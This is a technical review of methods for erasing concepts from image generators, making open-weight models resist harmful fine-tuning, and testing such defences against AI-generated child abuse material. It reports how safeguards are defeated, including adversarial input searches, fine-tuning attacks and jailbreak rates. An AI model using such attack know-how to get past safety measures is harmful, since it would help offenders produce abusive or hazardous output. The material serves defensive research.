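*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces training with a single calculation. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only two kinds of matrix, both in the cross-attention layers. One converts each embedding of the prompt into a "key", which determines where the embedding affects the picture, and the other converts it into a "value", which determines what it adds.

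The developer lists embeddings to erase, E, and embeddings to preserve, P. Each erased embedding cᵢ gets a replacement output vᵢ*, which is the old matrix's output for something harmless, such as "art" in place of an artist's name or an empty prompt in place of "nudity". The new matrix W minimises

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

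W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. A simple case shows how it affects other words. Suppose the developer erases one embedding e and, instead of a list to preserve, uses a general penalty λ on changes to the matrix. For any other embedding x, the output then changes by

(v* − W_old e)(e · x) / (‖e‖² + λ)

The change is proportional to e · x, the overlap between the two embeddings. The edit therefore damages harmless words that overlap with the erased phrase, and it misses other descriptions of the same concept that overlap very little. Specifying a list of embeddings to preserve reduces the damage but does not help erase the missed descriptions.

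### Does erasure generate the concept?

ESD and UCE both need only words from the developer, but ESD makes the model partly generate the concept. ESD computes its target on noisy images x_t, which it gets from the model it is editing. At each update, that model starts from noise with the concept's name as its prompt and stops partway through generating an image. Gandikota and colleagues write that they "exploit the model's knowledge of the concept to synthesize training samples".

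With one sample per update, a full run produces about 1,000 partially generated samples, and the model has hardly changed when it produces the first ones. In its version of ESD, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used a guidance strength of 3, which pulls the samples further towards the concept. A sample may be almost pure noise or a nearly finished picture, depending on where the model stops. Each sample is stored in a compressed form that a decoder can turn into an image.

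Prompting a model with a concept's name and partly denoising a sample does no harm when the concept is a painting style, but for CSAM it conflicts with the US ban on prompting a model for such images. US law also counts electronic data that can be converted into an image as a visual depiction. Whether a half-denoised sample qualifies seems to be an open question, and a developer would be unwise to test it by producing one. Computing the training target on noisy versions of lawful pictures would avoid the sampling, but the developer would still be giving the forbidden prompt to the image network. The training images would also differ from those the model produces when it follows that prompt.

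UCE erases a concept by running the phrase for it through the text encoder and solving an equation, so erasure generates no images. Only its separate procedure for reducing bias generates images, for example to measure how many of the doctors in a model's images are women. One UCE experiment erased twenty sensitive phrases at once, including "child abuse". The legal problem arises afterwards, when the developer wants to check whether the edit worked.

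Many later methods use pictures of the unwanted concept again:

| Method | What it needs | Images of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | The concept's name | The model partly generates them |
| UCE | The name's text embedding | None |
| RECE | The same, plus further embeddings calculated from the edited weights | None |
| Co-Erasing | The name and reference images | Required |
| Example-based guidance | Keywords and example images | Required in its full form |

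RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), applies UCE, calculates an embedding that still evokes the concept, erases that too, and repeats. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which introduces Co-Erasing, argues that text-only methods suffer from the gap between words and pictures. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), Kil, Nam and colleagues similarly find a single text embedding too coarse for a broad category such as sexual content, so they divide the category into parts and illustrate each one. They report that much cruder sets of examples also work.

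### How well erasure holds

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could circumvent ESD, even with access to the weights. Later tests contradict this. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish removing a concept from merely avoiding it, where the model steers away from the concept but keeps the knowledge. They erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back without changing the weights. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts when prompted for those:

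| Method | Plain prompts | Automated search for inputs | Finishing a picture the original model began | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
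| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |

The search column gives the result of the more successful of two searches. The test in the fourth column shows that the edited model can still draw the concept once the picture is under way. This isn't a practical threat, because the test requires the original model, and anyone who has that doesn't need the edited one. The searches are more worrying because one kind works from example pictures of the concept, which an offender may have even when the developer doesn't.

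The three most robust methods would be the hardest to use lawfully against CSAM. Gradient ascent makes images of the concept less likely, so it needs such images. The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more readily, then subtracts that change from the original. STEREO searches for prompts that make the model produce the concept again. Only two of the seven methods, UCE and RECE, neither generate nor require images of the concept, but the searches recovered 71% of what UCE had erased and 58% of what RECE had erased.

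UCE was also weaker than ESD-u against nudity under ordinary prompts. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, UCE reduced the number of flagged images by 49% and ESD-u by 64%. The original ESD experiments had found an 83% reduction with the same prompts and detector, so figures from separate papers are not closely comparable.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) found that one adversarial attack succeeded about 20% of the time against both ESD and UCE, but only 2% of the time against a newer method that uses images as well as text. The older methods still depend on the prompts used in the edit, and the paper warns that different words with a related meaning can revive the concept. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering five methods, also found that they struggled with indirect descriptions.

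A developer limited to words can describe a concept with more than a single keyword. Pham and Bui (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, use a richer representation than a keyword and report stronger erasure, less damage to unrelated concepts and better resistance to recovery. Using fuller descriptions with UCE would still require no images, but they would have to cover what offenders ask for, which the developer may not know.

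Newer text encoders may make it harder to erase a concept by its name. *CGCE* (2025) reports that they spread a concept's meaning over the whole sentence, so an ordinary word such as "woman" can carry the unwanted meaning even after a filter has neutralised the explicit words. That finding concerns a method applied during image generation, but edits to individual embeddings plausibly have the same weakness.

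Adding a second text-based defence may not help either. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that had already unlearned nudity and blocked 72% of adversarial prompts. Steering it away from a list of forbidden terms left the rate at 72% with one method and lowered it to 68% with another. The model had learned to ignore those terms, so they no longer gave a direction to steer away from. Replacing them with an embedding recovered from 77 harmful images raised the rates to 99% and 96%, but a developer defending against CSAM would have no such images.

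### Damage to other concepts

Stronger erasure usually does more damage to other images. With η at 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity and reduced the accuracy of object images by 7%. With η at 10, it removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. Whole classes of object were even harder to remove. After ESD-u erased "French horn", a classifier recognised other objects in 49% of images, down from 76%. After it erased "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of images, because the model had lost mostly details such as crosses.

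On the same ten classes, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object from 78% to 3% on average, while ESD-u reduced it to 13%. UCE also left other objects intact. However, it could erase only about 100 artists before quality suffered. At 500 artists, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1. This limit could matter for a harm that takes hundreds of phrases to describe, although erasing phrases with similar meanings probably harms quality less than erasing unrelated artists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a later method that scales to more than 1,000 edits.

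*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts, and that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. A developer who erased "child" should therefore check related concepts, as with filtering. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that erasure can also weaken a model's general ability to combine objects and attributes correctly.

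Wei, Li and colleagues attribute part of the damage to UCE's objective, because it combines erasure and preservation in a single sum, where one can be traded for the other. Their paper *HOSE* (2026) allows only changes orthogonal to the embeddings to be preserved, so the outputs for those embeddings stay almost fixed. The method reduced harmful output by 80% compared with the unedited model, but image quality fell somewhat.

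A high erasure score can be a sign that the model is damaged. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that one method achieved 100% erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowered the model's score for matching images to prompts from 25.8 to 14.1. The paper's own method achieved 96.8% erasure and kept the score at 24.6. Kil and colleagues found that standard safety classifiers often rate meaningless noise as safe, so a broken model can pass a test that counts only harmful images.

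### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

Developers would ideally erase only the combination that makes an image abusive, and keep the model's ability to draw children and, if they want it, adult nudity. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tried this with lawful combinations, such as children drinking wine. Their method, CoGFD, first has a language model list other combinations with the same theme, such as boys drinking beer, while a second model checks the list. It then fine-tunes the generator to minimise

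α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp(Σ D(cᵢ))

Here D measures how far the edited model's noise predictions for a prompt have moved from the original model's. The first term falls as the predictions for the combination m move away, and the second rises if the predictions for its parts cᵢ also move away. D covers only the early steps of denoising, when the main structures of a picture form. Training on the first quarter of the steps lowered the score for how well pictures matched the forbidden prompts from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the separate parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter, when fine detail forms, had little effect on the combination.

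In a larger test, the researchers erased 100 pairings of an object with a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch, and then requested other pairings that shared the object or the style:

| | Shared object recognised | Shared style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

A model can therefore lose a combination and keep most of its ability to draw the parts, at least under ordinary prompts. But none of Nie and colleagues' six measures involved searching for inputs that would bring the combination back. The model can still draw both parts, so an input that the training missed could combine them again. CoGFD also prompts the image network with the forbidden combination during training, which raises the same legal problem as ESD, although the images at that stage are mostly noise.

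UCE avoids this, but its linear edit cannot always erase a combination of concepts without damaging its parts. If the combination's embedding were exactly the sum of its parts' embeddings, any matrix that preserved the outputs for the parts would also preserve the output for the combination. Real text encoders are not that simple, so UCE can partly separate the combination from its parts. But the closer the combination's embedding is to that sum, the more UCE must damage the parts to erase it.

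### Exact unlearning and concept fusion

All these methods are approximate. They make a concept less likely to appear, but do not guarantee that any training image has stopped influencing the model. Exact unlearning guarantees this for a chosen set of images S. If A is the training procedure and D the dataset, unlearning is exact when the resulting model has the same distribution as A(D \ S), a model trained without S.

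The direct way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch. Some methods organise the original training so that only part of it needs repeating, but developers cannot apply them to a model trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) also describes "inexact" methods, which change the existing weights and come with a proof that the result is probably similar to a retrained model. Nearly all of these are for classifiers rather than generative models. Bogen and colleagues class edits aimed at a model's outputs as suppression, which they consider closer to alignment than to unlearning.

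Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM requires exact unlearning, so that abuse images in the training data have no effect on what the model produces. This would give survivors an assurance they cannot get from erasing a concept by its name. But it requires finding every such image first, and retraining is expensive. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of GPU time.

Even exact unlearning does not prevent concept fusion. If only CSAM is unlearned, the model is guaranteed to behave like one trained on the remaining lawful pictures, but such a model may still combine children with adult sexual content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though it was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him and saw him only in personal photographs. They conclude that removing CSAM from the training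 data may be necessary but is not sufficient.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, shows the difference between removing data and controlling outputs, although its filter was imperfect, so it was not a case of exact unlearning. On the prompts used to test ESD-u, it produced 417 images with exposed body parts, about three times as many as ESD-u. A developer could put every picture of a child into S, but that would be concept filtering again, with the same drawbacks.

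## Resisting harmful fine-tuning without the harmful data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on whatever its developer removed. Ordinary refusal training stops working after a handful of fine-tuning steps, and 200 pictures were enough to teach an image generator a character it had never seen. A developer can try to release a model that learns little from such training, but the usual method for producing one requires the harmful data.

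### An attack inside the defence

Let θ be the weights that the developer releases and D the attacker's harmful data. The attacker starts from θ, trains on D for some number of steps, and ends with new weights A(θ, D). Let L_h measure how badly a model does at the harmful task, and L_b how badly it does at everything else. The developer looks for the θ that minimises

L_b(θ) − λ L_h(A(θ, D))

where λ sets the weight given to resisting the attack. The attacker's training is an optimisation too, and it tries to make L_h small, so one optimisation sits inside the other. The inner loop simulates the attack, and the outer loop adjusts θ so that the attack achieves less.

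A single step of the attack shows what the outer loop has to change. With learning rate α, the attacker moves from θ to θ − α∇L_h(θ), and the harmful loss becomes approximately

L_h(θ) − α‖∇L_h(θ)‖²

Refusal training and unlearning raise the first term, but they can leave a model that looks safe and still has a large gradient toward the harmful ability. A tamper-resistant model also needs a small gradient, both at θ and along the path the attacker will follow.

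Both terms depend on harmful data. The developer needs one set to simulate the attack and a separate set to measure its effect.

### Self-destructing models and TAR

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) applied this scheme to a language model in *Self-Destructing Models*. They aimed to make a released model no more useful to an attacker than one with random weights. For a given amount of data, they measured the attacker's advantage as the best score from fine-tuning the released model minus the best score from fine-tuning a random one. The defence succeeds if the difference is zero or less.

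Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the very small model BERT-tiny, using professional biographies with the pronouns neutralised. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. After simulated attacks of just 16 steps, attackers who fine-tuned the model for up to 1,000 steps, with 50 attempts to find the best settings, did about as well as if they had started from random weights. When the researchers removed information about gender without simulating an attack, fine-tuning brought the ability back as if they had done nothing. They acknowledge that a developer must collect data for a harmful task to block it, and that collecting this data is itself risky.

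Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, scaled the idea up to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight chat model. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats these steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Choose a simulated attack, and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
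2. At intervals during the attack, test the copy on separate harmful text.
3. Calculate which change in the copy's weights would make it do worse on that text, and apply the change to the original model.
4. Train the original on harmless text as well, keeping its internal activations close to what they were.

When the researchers trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Maximising the entropy of predictions from the attacker's copy of the model, which means spreading probability as evenly as possible across candidate next words, worked better and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

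They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, on which guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. The last column averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long:

| Subject and safeguard | General knowledge | WMDP score before attacks | WMDP score after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
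| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning undid nearly all of RMU's effect in biology and chemistry, but little of TAR's. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about eleven percentage points.

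TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak (31.4% versus 14.7%).

TAR's resistance also depends on which attacks the developer simulated. An early version did not include attacks that alternate between harmless and harmful text, and two such attacks raised the biology score to 58.7% on average. After the researchers added a short version of these attacks to the simulated set, the average fell to 29.7%. The finished model's resistance to LoRA still varied, which matters because people who adapt image generators to produce CSAM commonly use LoRA.

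Another group, Qi and colleagues, found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and found that a software fault had reused data orderings from training in their own tests. After they corrected the fault, TAR still resisted attacks of up to 500 steps. This fits the wider record. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of examples, but that even the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

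### Stand-ins for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied the stand-in for harmful data that most of this research uses. WMDP has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself, on the theory that a model without the expert knowledge will lack the hazardous knowledge too. The benchmark also provides collections of papers for unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, still uses the papers as the material a model should forget and the questions as the test.

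A defence trained on substitute text must also work against the text an attacker will use. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this in biology. Their simulated attacks during training used text on cell biology and a general collection of biology questions. The real attacks included two that used WMDP's own biosecurity papers, which were not used in training. They report that TAR resisted these too. TAR still allowed harmless fine-tuning. Training on economics texts raised the biology-safeguarded model's economics score by five points and its WMDP score by only two.

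This result is encouraging because a developer could lawfully collect ordinary biology text for almost any purpose. But it comes from only one subject and one model. The researchers could not find unseen data of similar quality for chemistry or cybersecurity.

The defence must also carry over from WMDP to knowledge that is really dangerous, which these experiments don't test. There is a fairly good argument that it will for weapons, because the expert knowledge in WMDP is a prerequisite for the hazardous kind. Most visual proxies lack this property. A model doesn't have to be able to draw a child wearing glasses before it can draw CSAM, so a generator that resisted learning the proxy might still learn to produce CSAM.

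WMDP scores can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three language models tested picked the right answer from the options alone.

### Perturbing activations instead of simulating an attack

Some defences replace the simulated attack with a disturbance that the developer can calculate without the attacker's data. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, studied companies that let customers fine-tune a model by uploading data. They found that a few harmful examples shift the model's internal activations, and they suggest that this drift is what breaks its safety training. Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers while its activations are being pushed around. It minimises, over θ,

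max L_s(θ, e) for all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

where L_s is the loss on safety training examples, e is a disturbance added to the activations, and ρ limits its size. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the worst disturbance is approximately ρg/‖g‖. Each update therefore runs the model twice, first to find the disturbance and then to train with it in place. Storing a disturbance for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) investigates disturbing only some layers.

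Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine made safety training more robust to harmful fine-tuning on several open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, while preserving the models' reasoning on benign prompts. They designed it for cases where a customer uploads fine-tuning data containing a few harmful examples. Somebody who has the weights can keep training until the activations have moved further than ρ, the largest shift Vaccine trains the model to withstand. Tamirisa and colleagues object that researchers had tested Vaccine and similar defences against few attacks, or had found only limited robustness. Vaccine doesn't need harmful answers, but it still involves some harmful data, because safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals.

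Latent adversarial training also disturbs activations, but uses disturbances chosen to push the model towards unwanted behaviour. Stephen Casper and three co-authors proposed it in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures. A disturbance inside the model may set off such a failure even if the developer doesn't know which prompt would cause it.

O'Brien and colleagues combined a version of this method with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Their version used harmful or hazard-related examples to define the behaviour to suppress. The combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid both, so an attacker would not have needed harmful data.

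### Making all later training slow

A developer can also choose weights that are hard to fine-tune on any data. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, because the learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest direction. The condition number κ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, even the best fixed learning rate leaves (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the error after each step. Removing 99% of the error takes about 230 steps if κ is 100, and about 23,000 if κ is 10,000.

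A toy example shows how to raise κ without changing what a model computes. Suppose the developer stores each weight w as a product c·v, where c is fixed and training adjusts only v. A step with learning rate α then changes w by αc² times its gradient. If c is 0.1, w changes a hundred times more slowly. If c varies across weights, no single learning rate suits them all.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) develop a much more sophisticated version, SpecDef, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. SpecDef alters the spectral structure of the weights, which is roughly how strongly each weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. They prove that this slows both gradient descent and second-order methods, which normally correct for uneven curvature, as long as the attacker doesn't adapt. Experiments confirmed the slowdown.

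Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the extra size grows only linearly. In the toy example, the attacker multiplies c by v and trains w directly. The result covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, so they conclude that researchers need a different kind of defence.

Even against an attacker who doesn't adapt, a defence that depended only on the weights could not distinguish harmful from benign fine-tuning. It would slow a hospital adapting the model to its own records as much as it would slow an offender.

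### Never teaching the model

O'Brien and colleagues took a different approach, which was to keep the knowledge out of the model from the beginning. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological threats:

1. A language model read the WMDP biosecurity papers set aside for building the filter and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a further check, the list had 6,178 terms.
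2. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. The stronger version of the filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. The weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and deleted only those it judged relevant.

The whole filtering process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a mixed test set, although more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. Developers can use such a crude filter when they have plenty of other text to train on.

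The researchers removed the WMDP questions that models could guess from the options. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both:

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

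O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biosecurity papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. They report an improvement over earlier defences of more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

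However, the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering removed at most about half of that margin. The attack was also modest, taking 17 hours on two graphics cards and using less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

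A model that lacks harmful knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Also training the filtered models on deliberately false biology documents gave no clear benefit and raised their scores on some tests.

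Filtering also seems to work only for some harms. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. The models resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better, and were more vulnerable to prompts containing several harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which don't require such knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some niche scientific topics, and that it was ineffective in one test of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

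The method still uses labelled examples, because the filter was built from 24,453 papers that experts had selected. But those papers are lawful substitutes for the harmful material, and the filter can cover a broader subject than the harmful material does. For example, a developer could remove advanced text on nuclear engineering without knowing which details are secret.

### Why filtering looks better for text than for images

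Filtering children out of an image generator's training data made the model only slightly harder to misuse, and a short round of fine-tuning reversed much of the effect. Part of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* comes from what the models had to learn. A model can't infer what a particular experiment found from general knowledge of biology, so if nothing in its training data reports the result, it can only guess. An image generator can fill such a gap by combining concepts it learned separately (concept fusion), so a filter has to remove those concepts as well.

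The attackers also needed different data. Ordinary pictures of children, which anyone can collect, restored the missing concept in the image generators. Restoring a model's knowledge of a field of biology requires specialised documents. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and papers, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect data to limit attackers more than computing power does. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data will be a real obstacle. It would be a weak obstacle for an attacker who wants a few facts and already has the document containing them.

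Some of the contrast comes from the tests. The text experiments averaged over hundreds of separate facts, while the image experiments asked for one concept and counted how many attempts it took to get it. Anyone can see whether a picture shows what they asked for, so an offender making images can discard the failures. By the measure Q, a model that guesses at random among four answers also looks very insecure, because eleven guesses give a 95% chance of including the right one, even though the attacker wouldn't know which guess was right.

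*Deep Ignorance* is therefore encouraging for preventing fine-tuning from teaching text models about weapons, but it provides little evidence about CSAM, which combines familiar visual concepts and is recognisable to an offender at a glance.

### Blocking two concepts together

The ideal defence for an open-weight image generator would let people fine-tune it on pictures of children, or on adult sexual content, but not on both. Kale and colleagues call such defences largely unexplored, and say that ways of preventing harmful LoRA fine-tuning are lacking too. If D₁ and D₂ are the two sets of pictures, L₁ and L₂ the losses on each concept, and L₁₂ the loss on the combination, the developer wants

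L₁(A(θ, D₁)) and L₂(A(θ, D₂)) to be low, but L₁₂(A(θ, D₁ ∪ D₂)) to be high.

This is difficult because training on two concepts is nearly the same as training on each separately and adding the results. If the combined loss is the sum of the two losses, one gradient step on both sets is exactly the sum of a step on each. An attacker could train separately on concepts the developer allows and combine the results, or train on one and then the other, much like the alternating attacks that broke the early version of TAR. The defence would have to allow each change alone but block the combination.

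The developer also needs to calculate L₁₂, which directly requires CSAM, even though an attacker could produce the combination from two lawful sets. The developer could use a lawful pair of concepts in place of the forbidden pair, but would then have to show that the resistance carries over.

The defence could instead aim for general collapse, so that a model trained on both concepts can no longer draw anything well. The outer loop could measure this collapse with harmless pictures. Similarly, TAR models lose general knowledge when an attack on them fails. But the simulated attack would still involve training a copy of the generator on children and adult sexual content together, and that copy might be able to produce CSAM until the defence worked.

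Kale and colleagues recommend that companies work with hotlines and the police to get secure, limited access to real material for this purpose. Hotlines are not allowed to generate CSAM, but their permission to train on it might be enough, because the usual training loss for a diffusion model only requires adding noise to an existing picture and checking the model's prediction of the noise. The hotline would still create a model able to generate the material, even if only temporarily, and would need legal advice on whether its permission covers this. It would also need the hardware, since TAR took eight high-end graphics cards for a modestly sized language model.

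## Testing a defence when the harm may not be produced

A hotline that helped build a tamper-resistant image generator would still need to check whether the defence worked. American hotlines are not allowed to run the obvious test, which is to attack the generator and see whether it produces CSAM.

### Why a missing test matters more than missing training data

Developers can work around a lack of training examples because they can judge a defence by its results. If a police force finds that a detector trained on unlikely substitutes catches 95% of real CSAM, nobody has to show that the substitutes resembled CSAM. A cleared agency can check Anthropic's nuclear classifier in the same way, by testing it on questions about real secrets.

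Substitutes can't make up for a missing test, because results on them are reliable only to the extent that they resemble CSAM. Without a real test, the developer can't tell whether the defence detects 95% of CSAM or 30%, or which of two versions is better, and so can't improve it by trial and error.

Testing a classifier also requires less from whoever holds the material than training one does. A few hundred real cases can be enough to measure a detection rate fairly well, and the holder can run the test and send back only that rate, instead of a trained classifier that might reveal the images.

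Generators are harder to test than detectors. An authorised body can run a detector on images that already exist, but testing a generator means prompting it for new images, and each time the defence fails, the generator creates another piece of CSAM.

### What developers do instead

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that companies cannot verify whether their safeguards work because the law blocks them from testing or makes testing very risky. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says that most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

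One indirect method is to test the two parts of the harm separately. Mithani reports Thorn's suggestion that a model able to draw both a child and a nude adult should be treated as able to combine them. This is a sensible warning sign, but it can't measure a safeguard that targets only the combination, because the model will still draw each part when the safeguard works. Lawful combinations, such as a child wearing glasses, do test whether a model can combine concepts, though they show failure more easily than success.

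Other companies may not test at all. Meta, Microsoft and CivitAI, a site where people share image models, committed in 2024 to principles from Thorn that include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Mithani found that few companies discuss such work publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. One of Thorn's senior engineers said that even its staff would do more red-teaming if they knew which parts were legally risky.

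Sites that host models have the further problem of judging files that other people trained. CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month, and it still depends on users and outsiders to flag harmful ones.

### Gaussian probing

A team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn has developed a way to screen these files without producing a picture. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing. It works as follows:

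1. Add the LoRA to the image generator it was made for.
2. Start from random noise, with no prompt, and run the generator's denoising process for 30 steps.
3. Record the activations in a few chosen layers at every step.
4. Average them over the steps, repeat with other samples of noise, and average again.
5. Give the result to a linear classifier, which labels the LoRA as ordinary, adult or CSAM.

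Let H_t(Δ, ν) be the activations at step t when a model carrying the LoRA Δ starts from noise ν. With m samples of noise and T steps, the LoRA's signature is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σ_t H_t(Δ, νⱼ)

The reason to expect this to work comes from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

H_t(Δ, ν) − H_t(0, ν) ≈ J_t(ν) Δ

Here J_t(ν) measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. A change that makes no difference to the model's processing is multiplied by zero. Two LoRAs that do the same job should therefore have similar signatures, even if their makers used different training settings. A LoRA can also shift the activations in only a limited number of directions, so a simple linear classifier may be enough to separate harmful LoRAs from harmless ones.

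Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the signature converges to a fixed value as the number of noise samples grows, and that a suitable classifier will then be correct if a clear margin separates the classes. Only an experiment can show whether such a margin exists.

An earlier method of auditing models without generating images required a few pictures of the target concept, which rules it out for CSAM. Gaussian probing needs no pictures and no prompt, and nobody decodes the model's output. But it runs the denoising process, so it raises the same legal question as the part-finished samples in ESD, the erasure method. Suriyakumar and colleagues present Gaussian probing as legally viable. They chose not to optimise the noise to make the classifier more accurate, because optimised noise might lead a model to generate CSAM, and searching for such noise might count as intent to generate it.

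### Ordinary and adult LoRAs

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 LoRAs on general image collections and 1,000 on adult pornography, after using Thorn's software to remove any suspected CSAM. They covered three open-weight generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev) and varied the training settings at random so that a classifier could not rely on them. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed copy of each LoRA's raw weights.

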